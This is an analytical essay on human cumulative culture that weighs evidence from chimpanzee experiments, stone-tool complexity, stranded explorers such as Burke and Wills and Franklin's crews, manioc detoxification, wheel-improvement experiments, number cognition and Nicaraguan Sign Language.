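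In three months, no chimpanzee got the machine to work. They evidently wanted the peanuts, because both groups broke the lid off in the first week and ate them. The machines stayed in place for another eight months with less supervision, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

The researchers then trained one adult female in each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch her. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing it done at least nine times. Another chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 successes but never managed it.

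To check that the 14 chimpanzees had learned socially, the researchers tested whether the order in which they learned followed who had watched whom, and it did. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes started trying sooner, and succeeded sooner once they had started. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because social learning could account for anywhere between 18.5% and 100% of the cases.

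The experiment still has weaknesses. Thieves stole recordings of hundreds of early attempts, so the evidence that the chimpanzees tried hard in the first phase rests partly on the researchers' own observations. The set-up also changed in the second phase, when the machine was on the mesh of an indoor building and an experimenter supplied the peanuts. The link between watching and learning makes it unlikely that this change explains the whole result, but testing the new set-up on a group without a trained demonstrator would have been a useful check.

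The main dispute is over what the chimpanzees learned. Van Leeuwen and colleagues see their results as a challenge to Tennie's hypothesis, but they accept that the chimpanzees may not have copied the actions. Seeing that balls go into drawers might have been enough for them to work out the rest. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* gives Tennie's hypothesis some support. Four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary did not learn to make and use sharp stone flakes in six kinds of social learning trial, including full demonstrations. However, the sample was small and the demonstrators were human.

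Tennie's hypothesis is also hard to refute. A latent solution appears only when opportunity, need, motivation and timing are right, so a defender can always say that the right conditions did not occur in three months, or in eleven. The hypothesis predicts less each time someone defends it this way. It now seems more likely than not that chimpanzees can learn some things from others that they would hardly ever discover alone, though perhaps only slowly and with many failures.

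### Tools that spread with migrating females

Both experiments put a finished skill into a group, so neither could show animals building one up. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues looked for signs of such accumulation in wild chimpanzees. Some chimpanzees use a toolset, several tools in sequence, while others use only one of its components. The researchers compared the tools and other traditions of all four chimpanzee subspecies with genetic markers of recent migration.

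UZH News' *Chimpanzee culture* reports that when one site had a complex toolset and another had a simpler version, the markers indicated that females had moved between them in the past. Gunasekaram and colleagues infer that migrants brought techniques with them and that chimpanzees then added to these or combined them with local ones.

Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing accumulation, but its evidence is the most indirect. Genes can show that a female moved, but not what anyone learned from her. Her arrival might have prompted others to reinvent a technique, as Tennie would expect, and related groups may also live in similar habitats that call for similar tools. The study also doesn't rule out that one chimpanzee could have invented a whole toolset. Gunasekaram and colleagues find only "a few instances" of cumulative culture and call it incipient. They think it stayed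 that way because contact between groups was limited, whereas in our genus more movement between groups made people dependent on exchange. Their explanation fits the collective brain account better than the view that the difference lies in how well individuals copy.

### Does human culture differ because it never stops?

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that other species accumulate culture. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other kinds of inheritance: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical marks that affect how genes work, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its young. They conclude that neither accumulation nor highly accurate transmission is unique to human culture, so these are unlikely to explain its success. The other systems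 run into limits and stop developing, whereas human culture, as Morgan puts it in SciTechDaily, "can accumulate but then it never has to stop".

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already proposed studying human culture as an open-ended process, because cultural accumulation had turned out not to be unique to humans.

Morgan and Feldman also conclude that human culture is unique, but they attribute this to its open-endedness. Tomasello's ratchet depends on faithful copying, and they argue that a species could copy faithfully and still reach a dead end. If they are right, skilled copying is not enough for the cultural intelligence hypothesis to explain human success. But open-endedness does not yet explain much either, because saying that human culture keeps going comes close to describing what we want to explain.

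Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, argues that human culture remains open-ended because people keep finding new physical, chemical or biological effects to exploit. Making better use of effects they already exploit eventually reaches a limit. A stone edge can get only so sharp, and a pigeon can't find a route shorter than a straight line. But someone who notices that resin will hold a blade to a handle makes a whole new set of tools possible. If he is right, individual insight may have a larger role than it has in the ratchet argument, although luck could also produce these discoveries.

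Open-endedness is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe that a process never stops. People made handaxes about 1.75 million years ago and were still making them more than a million years later. An observer halfway through that period might well have concluded that human culture had reached its limit too. So if open-endedness is what distinguishes human culture, our ancestors may have acquired it late.

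### Counting the steps in stone tools

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, tried to date when tools became too complex to make without cumulative culture. They counted the steps, which they call procedural units, in 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. A sharp flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three steps to make, while a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, took 19.

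Paige and Perreault then estimated what toolmakers can achieve without inherited know-how, using the tools of other primates, experiments with inexperienced modern stoneworkers, and random flaking. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*, ancient toolmaking sequences had only two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago. Over the next 1.2 million years they reached seven. By around 600,000 years ago they could have as many as 18, well beyond the comparison cases. Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture had begun by then, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

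The date is best understood as a minimum age for cumulative culture. The method can detect accumulation only after it has produced very elaborate stone tools, and people might have been improving simpler tools long before that. The comparison cases could also make the date too late. Modern beginners have modern brains and a lifetime's experience of manufactured objects, so a tool they can improvise may have been well beyond an early hominin (a member of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage).

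Other evidence also suggests an earlier start. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) reviews evidence that hominins were systematically making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, planning the production of large flakes from about 900,000 years ago and making barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago. Key also warns that early archaeological sites very rarely capture the full span of a practice. Wood and other plant materials survive much less often than stone, so much of what early people made is probably missing.

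On the other hand, the number of steps does not measure how hard a tool is to invent, because a patient person could discover a long sequence of easy steps one at a time. And with only 62 sequences for 3.3 million years, the maximum number of steps for any period may depend heavily on which tools archaeologists happen to have studied. The archaeologist Ceri Shipton has also questioned how widespread accumulation was in the Palaeolithic, arguing that some traditions built up while others stayed the same or changed in cycles.

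Even a continuous record of toolmaking doesn't show when people began to depend on copying. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps between dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early industry of simple flakes and cores. They found none long enough to suggest that people had ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. Teaching in each generation could explain this continuity, but so could constant reinvention, if simple flakes were a latent solution that early hominins could arrive at without copying.

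In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) assessed what kind of social learning each of 103 practices that appeared in the Palaeolithic would have needed to survive from one generation to the next. They concluded that people could explain things openly, perhaps with both gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. The agreement with Paige and Perreault is encouraging, but both studies depend on the same patchy record. Colagè and d'Errico also had to judge how hard each practice was to learn, and they acknowledge that their own experience as modern archaeologists affects those judgements.

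The date when accumulation began matters for the theory that culture enlarged the brain. Fossil skulls show that much of the growth in the human brain came before 600,000 years ago. If people had no know-how until then that one person couldn't have invented alone, it can't have driven the earlier growth. Supporters of the cultural brain hypothesis could reply that a larger brain helps an animal learn from others even when culture doesn't accumulate, or that accumulation began long before stone tools show it. The bone tools make the second reply plausible, but they don't show that one hominin couldn't have invented the skill of making them.

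## What do the lost explorers show?

Capable adults in a place where they lack inherited know-how give more direct evidence of how much people depend on it than stone tools do. Boyd and colleagues call such cases "the lost European explorer experiment" and pair them with cases of whole societies that lost technologies. The explorers typically get stranded in unfamiliar country where local people are flourishing. They have time to learn and every reason to try, yet they die or suffer terribly, and those who survive often do so because local people help them. If humans spread into so many habitats mainly by working things out for themselves, the explorers should have been able to do the same.

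### Burke and Wills on Cooper Creek

In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills set out to cross Australia from south to north. Henrich and McElreath use the expedition to introduce the argument in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. In December, Burke left a depot on Cooper Creek, in the desert interior, with Wills, John King, a man named Gray, several camels, a horse and twelve weeks' food. They reached the tidal swamps of the north coast in eight weeks, but the journey back took longer than planned. They ate some of their pack animals, and Gray died. The other three got back to the depot on 21 April 1861, after 18 weeks, and found that their support party had recently left.

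The explorers tried to reach a police station about 240 km to the south, but couldn't find enough water and turned back to the creek. The Yandruwandha, the Aboriginal people who lived there, were eating well. The anthropologist Philip Clarke describes their dealings with the explorers in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023). In April the explorers got 12 pounds of fish for some matches and a few pieces of strap. In May the Yandruwandha gave them more fish and bread than they could eat.

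The bread came from nardoo, a small fern that grows on mudflats after rain and leaves hard spore cases behind when it dies. The explorers had eaten the bread without seeing how people gathered or began to prepare the nardoo, and Wills at first looked for a tree. They found the plant on 17 May, took a pounding stone from a deserted shelter and started to make their own bread, but they grew weaker. In his last journal entry, on 29 June, Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant" except for the weakness. He and Burke died soon afterwards.

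In Henrich and McElreath's version, King then wandered into the desert, delusional, and the Yandruwandha rescued him. In King's own narrative, quoted in Papers Past's *Triumphs & Tragedies*, local people instead heard his gun, came to meet him and took him to their camp, where they fed him. He shot birds for his hosts and treated a woman's injured arm, and he stayed with them until a relief party found him on 15 September. King therefore survived mainly because other people fed him, and he doesn't seem to have mastered their way of life in those weeks.

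### What was wrong with the nardoo?

The usual explanation for the deaths is beriberi, which Earl and McCleary proposed in *Nature* in 1994. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1), and a lack of thiamine damages the nerves and the heart. King's later health fits this explanation, because he had lasting nerve damage and died at 33.

Sources agree less about what the Yandruwandha did differently. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, the explorers didn't know they had to soak the nardoo. The Australian Native Plants Society describes people mixing the flour with enough water to wash away or dilute the enzyme. But Philip Clarke quotes an 1894 description from south-west Queensland in which people pounded the spore cases, kneaded the flour with water and baked it in ashes, with no separate washing. The Friends of the Australian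 National Botanic Gardens, in *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, add that local methods removed only part of the danger, and that the Yandruwandha also got vitamins from a varied diet.

The experience of two other expedition members makes this explanation less certain. Late in 1860, Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson got lost while carrying dispatches to Burke. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people and went back for help. The two men lived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day, and when the rescuers arrived, McPherson was apparently gathering nardoo and Lyons was baking it. They may have learned from local people how to prepare it properly, or a few weeks may have been too short for serious harm. Burke's party was also in much worse condition before it ate any nardoo. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* gives the cause of death as malnutrition made worse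 by beriberi, which seems a reasonable summary.

The kind of know-how the explorers lacked depends on these details. If the problem was how they prepared nardoo, they could hardly have discovered their mistake by trial and error, because the bread satisfied their hunger and the harm took weeks to appear. The Yandruwandha can't have known about the enzyme either, so their method may be an example of causal opacity, like the processing of poisonous manioc. If the problem was a diet of little but nardoo, the explorers mostly needed a way to catch fish. People on Cooper Creek did this by stretching finely woven nets of plant fibre across waterholes at night. Burke's party lived beside the creek and often ate fish that others had caught, but never worked out how to catch their own.

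### Franklin's men and the Netsilik

Sir John Franklin left England in 1845 with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the north of Canada. His expedition had a large library and three years' food, and Boyd and colleagues call it the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in 1846. By the time the crews abandoned them in April 1848, Franklin and 23 others were dead. The remaining 105 men set off on foot, and none survived.

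The island was in the territory of the Netsilik Inuit, who had lived there for centuries. Boyd and colleagues ask their readers to imagine being stranded on its coast in November, and list some of what they would need to know:

- How to make winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and how to stitch waterproof boots with thread made from sinew.
- How to build a snow house about 3 metres high, with a low entrance tunnel and a lining of skins, so that the air inside can reach 10 to 20°C while the walls stay close to freezing.
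- How to carve a lamp from soapstone and burn seal fat in it with a moss wick, since there are no trees for firewood.
- How to hunt a seal at its breathing hole. The hunter opens the hole, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covers most of it with snow again, ties a bit of down over the gap and waits, sometimes for hours. When the down moves he drives in a harpoon with a detachable head, then holds on to the line until the seal tires.
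- How to spear fish in summer, and how to strengthen a short bow with a web of sinew so that it can kill caribou from a distance.
- How to judge from the weather and the look of the ice when it is safe to travel.

Even among the Netsilik, nobody did all of this alone. Women did the fine sewing, and hunters worked in teams to watch as many breathing holes as possible.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that the sailors, though as intelligent as the Inuit, starved because they lacked this knowledge and failed to acquire it in two years. Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, adds that most of the men were young and healthy, and that they had no children or old people to support. In that respect their task was easier than a Netsilik family's.

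There are other explanations, and most could be partly true. Boyd and colleagues mention scurvy, and perhaps lead poisoning from tinned food. Scurvy fits their argument well, because fresh seal meat would have helped prevent it. Lead and infection fit it less well. When researchers exhumed three sailors who had died in the first winter, they found high levels of lead and signs of lung disease. It is hard to say how much the lead mattered, because many people in Victorian Britain had absorbed a lot of it. But if the men were already ill, or lead had impaired their judgement, their failure is a poor test of what healthy adults can work out.

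The size of the party is a more serious problem for the argument. Boyd and colleagues describe the island as "rich in animal resources" and point out that the Inuit name of its main harbour means "lots of fat", but elsewhere in the same paper they call the region harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards, and say that the people there lived in small groups. Inuit witnesses later told the American searcher Charles Francis Hall that a few families had met some of the sailors, given them seal meat and moved on. A place that can feed a few skilled families may not be able to feed 105 men who arrive together, so even expert hunters might have struggled to keep the party alive.

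The crews also had less chance to learn in those two years than it seems. For most of that time they had food on board and little reason to spend freezing nights beside a seal hole. By the time they needed to hunt seals, they were probably too weak to learn how.

### Which stories get told

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a widely read account of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, says that stranded explorers "usually starved to death". Checking this would require a list of all the parties that ran out of supplies in unfamiliar country, including those that got home without much trouble. The argument relies instead on a few disasters, which are famous because so many people died.

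Boyd and colleagues describe the experiment in a way that makes this problem harder to notice. Explorers who die support their argument, and so do explorers who survive because local people help them. Only explorers who survived without help would count against it, and a search for disasters won't find them.

*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) gives a more recent example with the same weakness. In 1854, the American naval officer Isaac Strain led 27 men across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama. The party ignored the advice of the local Cuna people and soon ran short of food. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make another that worked, and they poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Henrich suggests that monkeys from elsewhere would do better than humans in the same forest. They might, but nobody has tested this, and 21 of the 27 men survived, mostly by eating palm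 nuts, until a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides and canoes.

Strain and Burke were also unusually bad at accepting help, so their failures can't show how much a willing learner would have picked up. Burke once angrily refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver. State Library Victoria attributes his behaviour to a dislike of depending on people he considered inferior. Philip Clarke notes that Australian explorers routinely travelled with Aboriginal companions, who found water and food and negotiated with the people whose land they crossed. Burke took none on his dash to the coast. The three survivors later decided to try to live with the Yandruwandha, but by then Burke had damaged the relationship and the men were growing weak.

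The claim also covers a much longer period than the evidence. Boyd and colleagues argue that nobody could invent the Netsilik way of life in a lifetime. Burke, Wills and King had about ten weeks after they got back to the depot, and they were ill for much of that time. I doubt that any single person could invent sinew-backed bows, soapstone lamps and everything else on the list, even in forty healthy years, but a failure over ten weeks is weak evidence for that.

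### Explorers who did better

Comparisons between expeditions to the same place are more informative than the disasters alone. The relief party that found King had 12 men and two Aboriginal guides, Sandy and Frank. Its leader, Alfred Howitt, was an experienced bushman who made sure everyone often ate fresh succulent plants. His men largely avoided the illnesses that Burke's party had suffered on the same creek. They also travelled in a mild season and hadn't just walked to the north coast and back, so local knowledge was only one of their advantages.

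The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen provides the best-known comparison for Franklin. He spent two winters on King William Island from 1903 and sought out the Netsilik to learn how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. He and his crew then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. Boyd and colleagues treat his expedition as the same experiment as Franklin's, with a different result because Amundsen learned from local people. But he had only six men to feed, and his ship was still seaworthy and well supplied. He might have survived without learning from the Netsilik, though probably with more hardship and less success on land.

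John Rae, a Scottish surgeon with the Hudson's Bay Company, is arguably a better example because he depended more on hunting. He wintered in the Arctic in 1846–47 with about a dozen men, who lived largely on what they shot and caught. Rae had spent years learning from Indigenous people how to travel and hunt in the north, and in 1854 Inuit told him what had happened to Franklin's crews. His success supports the case for local know-how but also suggests that a capable outsider can learn much of it within a few years. Like Howitt and Amundsen, he led a small party.

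A few people have survived alone, but none of them started from nothing. Alexander Selkirk, the Scottish sailor whose story helped inspire *Robinson Crusoe*, lived on an uninhabited Pacific island for more than four years from 1704. He had a gun, a knife and other tools, and he hunted goats that earlier sailors had brought there. Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiaq seamstress, survived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic in 1923 after her last companion died. She grew up in a town, had little experience of hunting, and largely taught herself to trap foxes and shoot seals. Her case shows how much a determined person can learn alone, but she used rifles and traps that other people had invented, and she already knew how to sew skins.

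### Know-how and intelligence

The cases make it very likely that outsiders needed local know-how, or the help of people who had it, to live off the land for long in these places. The selection problem only slightly weakens this conclusion, because even the successful explorers relied on what others had taught them or made for them.

Some supporters go further, such as Laland and Rendell (2017), who write in a favourable review of Henrich's book that the secret of our species' success "is not our intelligence, but our culture". The explorers can't establish this. They were as intelligent as the people around them, so comparing the two groups can show that knowledge matters but not how much intelligence does. Testing the role of intelligence would require learners of different ability with the same access to local teachers. The comparisons of children and apes come closer to that, though differences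 in upbringing complicate them.

Boyd and colleagues more carefully conclude that their evidence rules out the idea that superior cognitive ability "alone" explains human adaptability. This is fair, but Pinker could accept it, since he also gives culture a large role.

The cases provide even less evidence about the collective brain. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite failed explorers as evidence that individual brains are rather limited in isolation. The failures support one premise of their theory, that people depend on accumulated knowledge. They don't show that larger or better-connected populations accumulate more of it, and the Netsilik and the Yandruwandha lived in small groups.

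The first people to reach Cooper Creek or the Arctic coast had no residents to teach them how to live there. They presumably arrived with skills from neighbouring regions and adapted them over generations, which still required people to keep the changes that worked.

In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book, Clarke and Heyes (2017) find his general thesis reasonable and agree that a solitary, uneducated human is usually unimpressive. But they object that he wants culture to improve without anyone being clever enough to recognise a good design, and doesn't explain why people would then copy improvements more often than mistakes. One possible answer is that learners copy older or more successful people, who tend to have better tools. But older people may have better tools because they have spent years improving them by trial and error. In that case, Clarke and Heyes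 argue, individual learning contributes at least as much as blind cultural selection does.

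## Does culture supply recipes, understanding or new ways of thinking?

Henrich's main example of a technique people copy without understanding is the processing of manioc (cassava), a starchy tropical root. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of his argument. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release hydrogen cyanide when eaten. These compounds protect the plant from insects, so it grows well even in poor soil. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly bitter manioc, although milder kinds are available.

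Tukanoan women scrape and grate manioc roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days before baking them into bread. Processing manioc takes about a quarter of their day.

Boiling alone would remove manioc's bitter taste and prevent vomiting and diarrhoea, but in bitter varieties it leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis after years of eating it. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the procedure only removes the bitterness, and drops the steps that seem unnecessary. Her food tastes good and she has more time for her children. When her family falls ill years later, she has no obvious reason to connect the illness with the missing steps. She can't learn from other people's mistakes either, because her neighbours process their manioc properly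 and hardly ever get ill.

This is a dangerous kind of causal opacity. Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trusted inherited practices over their own judgement. He also cites experiments on "overimitation", in which children and adults copy steps that seem to do nothing, even after an experimenter tells them not to.

### What happens when people skip a step

Something like the mother's experiment has happened in central Africa. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling compared a region affected by konzo, an irreversible paralysis of the legs, with an unaffected neighbouring region. Women in the affected region who were in a hurry to sell their cassava soaked it for only one night, while women in the other region kept strictly to four nights.

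Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) explain in *Konzo* that the paralysis comes on suddenly after several weeks of eating little except badly processed cassava. Some people blamed sorcery, and during a 1981 outbreak in Mozambique, health workers at first suspected a virus. The cause is also harder to see because the poison does more harm to people who lack protein. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in which people living only 5 km away had almost no konzo, apparently because they ate more fish or meat. Nzwalo and Cliff caution that the evidence that cyanide causes konzo comes mostly from comparing communities.

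These outbreaks support Henrich's claim that the danger is hard to see, but they don't suggest that people follow tradition on faith. Women shortened the soaking because they needed to sell quickly. People also adopted a new safety step more readily where they could see the disease. According to *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, 68–94% of households adopted an extra detoxifying step in parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo where konzo occurred every year. In three Mozambican villages with few or no new cases, 40% or fewer did.

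Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, argue that the Tukanoans don't need faith either. The early, laborious steps remove most of the poison, and their benefits are obvious because they make the food less bitter and prevent immediate sickness. Only the final wait has a hidden purpose, and waiting takes little effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich uses, whether the wait affects the taste. She replied that it lets the dough ferment, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer.

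This is a serious objection to using manioc as evidence of blind copying. But the technique is just as opaque, because a cook who waits for better bread still doesn't know she is removing cyanide. Mercier and Morin also accept that the Tukanoans may have acquired the taste because they already made bread this way. They suggest testing this by giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

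### A faster wheel

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide along it. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub, because closer weights made it easier to spin, and on how evenly they were arranged, because an uneven arrangement could give it a better start.

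French university students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Across 14 chains, the wheel's average speed on each student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The time it took to cover the track fell from about 29 seconds to 25, and the increase in speed closed roughly 70% of the gap to the maximum possible. The average score on the test of understanding barely changed, from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47.

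In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, but this made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a one-factor theory tended to try a narrower range of wheels, and they understood that factor better and the other one worse.

The result shows that a device can improve when average understanding does not. Understanding may still have played a part, because the first students already scored above the 3.3 expected from guessing and chose sensible arrangements more often than chance. The experiment also had no comparison with one person making all 25 attempts, so it can't show that improvement required a chain of people.

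### Does understanding improve too?

In *The elephant in the room* (2020), François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud give individual understanding a larger role. They focus on technical reasoning, a largely wordless ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one has learned to new situations. On this view, a learner who watches a toolmaker works out what the tool does and rebuilds the technique instead of simply copying the movements.

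Osiurak's team in Lyon suspected that the French students' test had hidden an improvement in understanding. It had a "no difference" option that was never correct, and students may have assumed it was correct on about a third of the questions. For *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. This time, understanding rose along with speed. The criticism is reasonable. The misleading option could easily have hidden a modest rise in understanding, but probably not a large one, because it would have lowered scores at every position in the chain.

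*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a later experiment in which participants received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. The wheels and people's understanding of them still improved, and their solutions became more alike. This suggests that people filled the gaps with their own reasoning.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), tested 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speed had no clear relationship with scores on the test of understanding, but people with faster wheels tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because it asked participants to compare wheels, when they had practised building them. But the written theories are also an imperfect measure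 of understanding. Each person had read the previous person's theory, so a good theory may have been partly copied. Theories and speeds also both tended to improve along the chain, which may partly explain why they were related.

The wheel is also a poor model for manioc processing. People can tell within half a minute whether a change has made the wheel faster, so they can keep good changes without knowing why they work, and they can also quickly learn how the wheel behaves. A manioc cook gets no such quick feedback about slow poisoning, and someone who was never told to wait two days could not work that out from how the root behaves. If copying explains how such a technique improved, people must have copied families who happened to be healthier, which wheel experiments do not test.

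A bow gives its maker quick feedback, but many more features affect how well it shoots. Derex and his colleagues argue that this would make a theory about one feature even more misleading. However, a bowmaker has years of practice, while the participants in Gothenburg made their choices on a computer and often didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them.

People can also pass on reasons and improve them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives an imaginary example in which people believe that hawk feathers make the best arrows because hawks fly fast. Someone later realises that the feathers work because of their twisted shape, and that twisted turkey feathers would do even better. The first explanation was wrong, but it gave the next person something to correct. Most real techniques probably combine copying with partial understanding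 of this kind.

In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex sees much value in Osiurak and Reynaud's account but objects that it neglects how much time and energy people would need to acquire skills without special abilities for social learning. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Cecilia Heyes asks whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning about physical things. She points out that activity in a particular brain network can't settle this, because a general mental process may still use specialised tissue.

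### Number words

Culture may also change how people think, and number is the best-studied example. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues found that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects accurately when they could see it, but made errors when they had to remember it. In a later experiment in another Pirahã village, people made errors even when the objects stayed in view. Number words may therefore do more than help people remember quantities.

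The Pirahã have little need for exact numbers, so their way of life could explain these results. Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues avoided this problem in *Number without a language model* (2011). They tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated in "homesign", gestures they had developed with their hearing families. All four had jobs, used money and lived among people who counted.

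The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they had seen. They were accurate up to about three, but above that their answers were often only approximate. They also made mistakes when they tried to match the number of objects the experimenter had laid out. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did much better, so a lack of schooling doesn't explain the homesigners' errors.

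Four people are a small sample, and they lacked a shared language, not just number words. Still, the results suggest that seeing other people use numbers isn't enough. Without a counting system, people seem able to estimate quantities and recognise very small numbers, but they have great difficulty keeping track of exactly seven things.

### Schooling and test scores

Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* They found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the type of study. The estimate was about 1 point in studies that adjusted for people's earlier scores, 2 points in studies of reforms that kept pupils at school longer, and 5 points in studies that compared children on either side of the cut-off age for starting school.

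Brighter children tend to stay at school longer, but these methods are designed to separate the effects of schooling from that tendency. It is less clear whether schooling strengthens reasoning in general or teaches narrower skills that the tests reward. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also couldn't tell whether the gains keep adding up over many years of school.

IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many industrialised countries during the twentieth century. James Flynn, the political scientist who made the rise famous, pointed out that the average person in 1900 would have scored around 70 by modern standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Since most people then were clearly not disabled, he thought the rise largely reflected new habits of mind, such as classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases, which people had learned from schools and modern jobs.

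Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that the collective brain helps to explain the rise in IQ scores, because a society's ideas can make its members better at solving problems. Better nutrition and health probably contributed too, so thinking tools can't explain the whole gain. The rise was much too fast for genetic change to explain. In Norway, where scores later fell, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the fall among brothers in the same families, which also suggests an environmental cause.

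### Instincts and gadgets

Heyes extends the idea of thinking tools by distinguishing cognitive instincts from "cognitive gadgets". Genetic evolution has mainly shaped instincts, which develop in much the same way in many environments, while cultural evolution has mainly shaped gadgets, which children acquire through particular kinds of social contact. Reading is the clearest example of a gadget, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and children rarely learn to read without being taught.

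In her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds are gadgets too. In her view, genes supply a simpler starter kit, including greater social tolerance, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning. If she is right, the toddlers who copied so much better than apes in 2007 had already learned some of the skills that the cultural intelligence hypothesis treats as part of human nature.

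She suggests that technical reasoning may be a gadget too. Children in Vanuatu copy unnecessary steps more faithfully than American children, which she would not expect if everyone applied the same technical reasoning in the same way. But she accepts that all children might have the ability but use it differently. Either way, wheel experiments on European students may be weak evidence of how people reasoned in the Stone Age.

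The main objection is that language and an understanding of other minds develop much more reliably than reading. Nearly all children acquire them, even though societies differ greatly in how adults talk to and teach children. A second objection is that children must be good at learning from people before they can acquire the gadgets that supposedly make them good at it. Heyes can reply that the starter kit is enough for children to begin learning. That may be true, but each addition to the kit brings her view closer to the one she rejects.

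Some experiments suggest that babies expect people to act on false beliefs, which would be hard to explain if children learned about false beliefs from conversation. But other researchers have struggled to repeat several of the results, so these experiments are weak evidence against Heyes.

### A language that children made

Nicaragua also provides the best evidence of what children bring to culture. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans grew up apart from one another. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. The teachers mainly tried to teach Spanish, with little success, but the children began to combine the gestures they used at home. Younger children learned this shared system and developed it into a more complex one, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

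Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) traced one of these changes in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*. They asked people to describe cartoon events such as a character rolling down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans usually showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture. Signers who joined the community later were more likely to make one sign for rolling and another for descending. People can recombine these separate signs to describe other events.

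No adult had taught the children to do this, so they can't simply have absorbed an existing grammar. A child can create some structure even without other signers. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that homesigners, deaf children who knew no sign language, put their gestures in a consistent order, which they hadn't copied from their parents. But no lone homesigner is known to have created a full language. That took a community and new groups of children who learned from older ones.

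The same community also gives some support to Heyes. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Senghas found that the first group of signers, by then adults, did worse than younger signers on tasks about what a mistaken person would do. The older signers' language had few signs for mental states. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better. The samples were small, but the results suggest that even adults with plenty of social experience may need language to reason well about beliefs.

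### What is left without culture?

These findings suggest that people who lack particular cultural tools can still estimate quantities, reason about simple devices and invent gestures with some structure. Tomasello and Moll's claim about the child on a desert island therefore looks too strong, although homesigners, unlike that child, grow up in human families.

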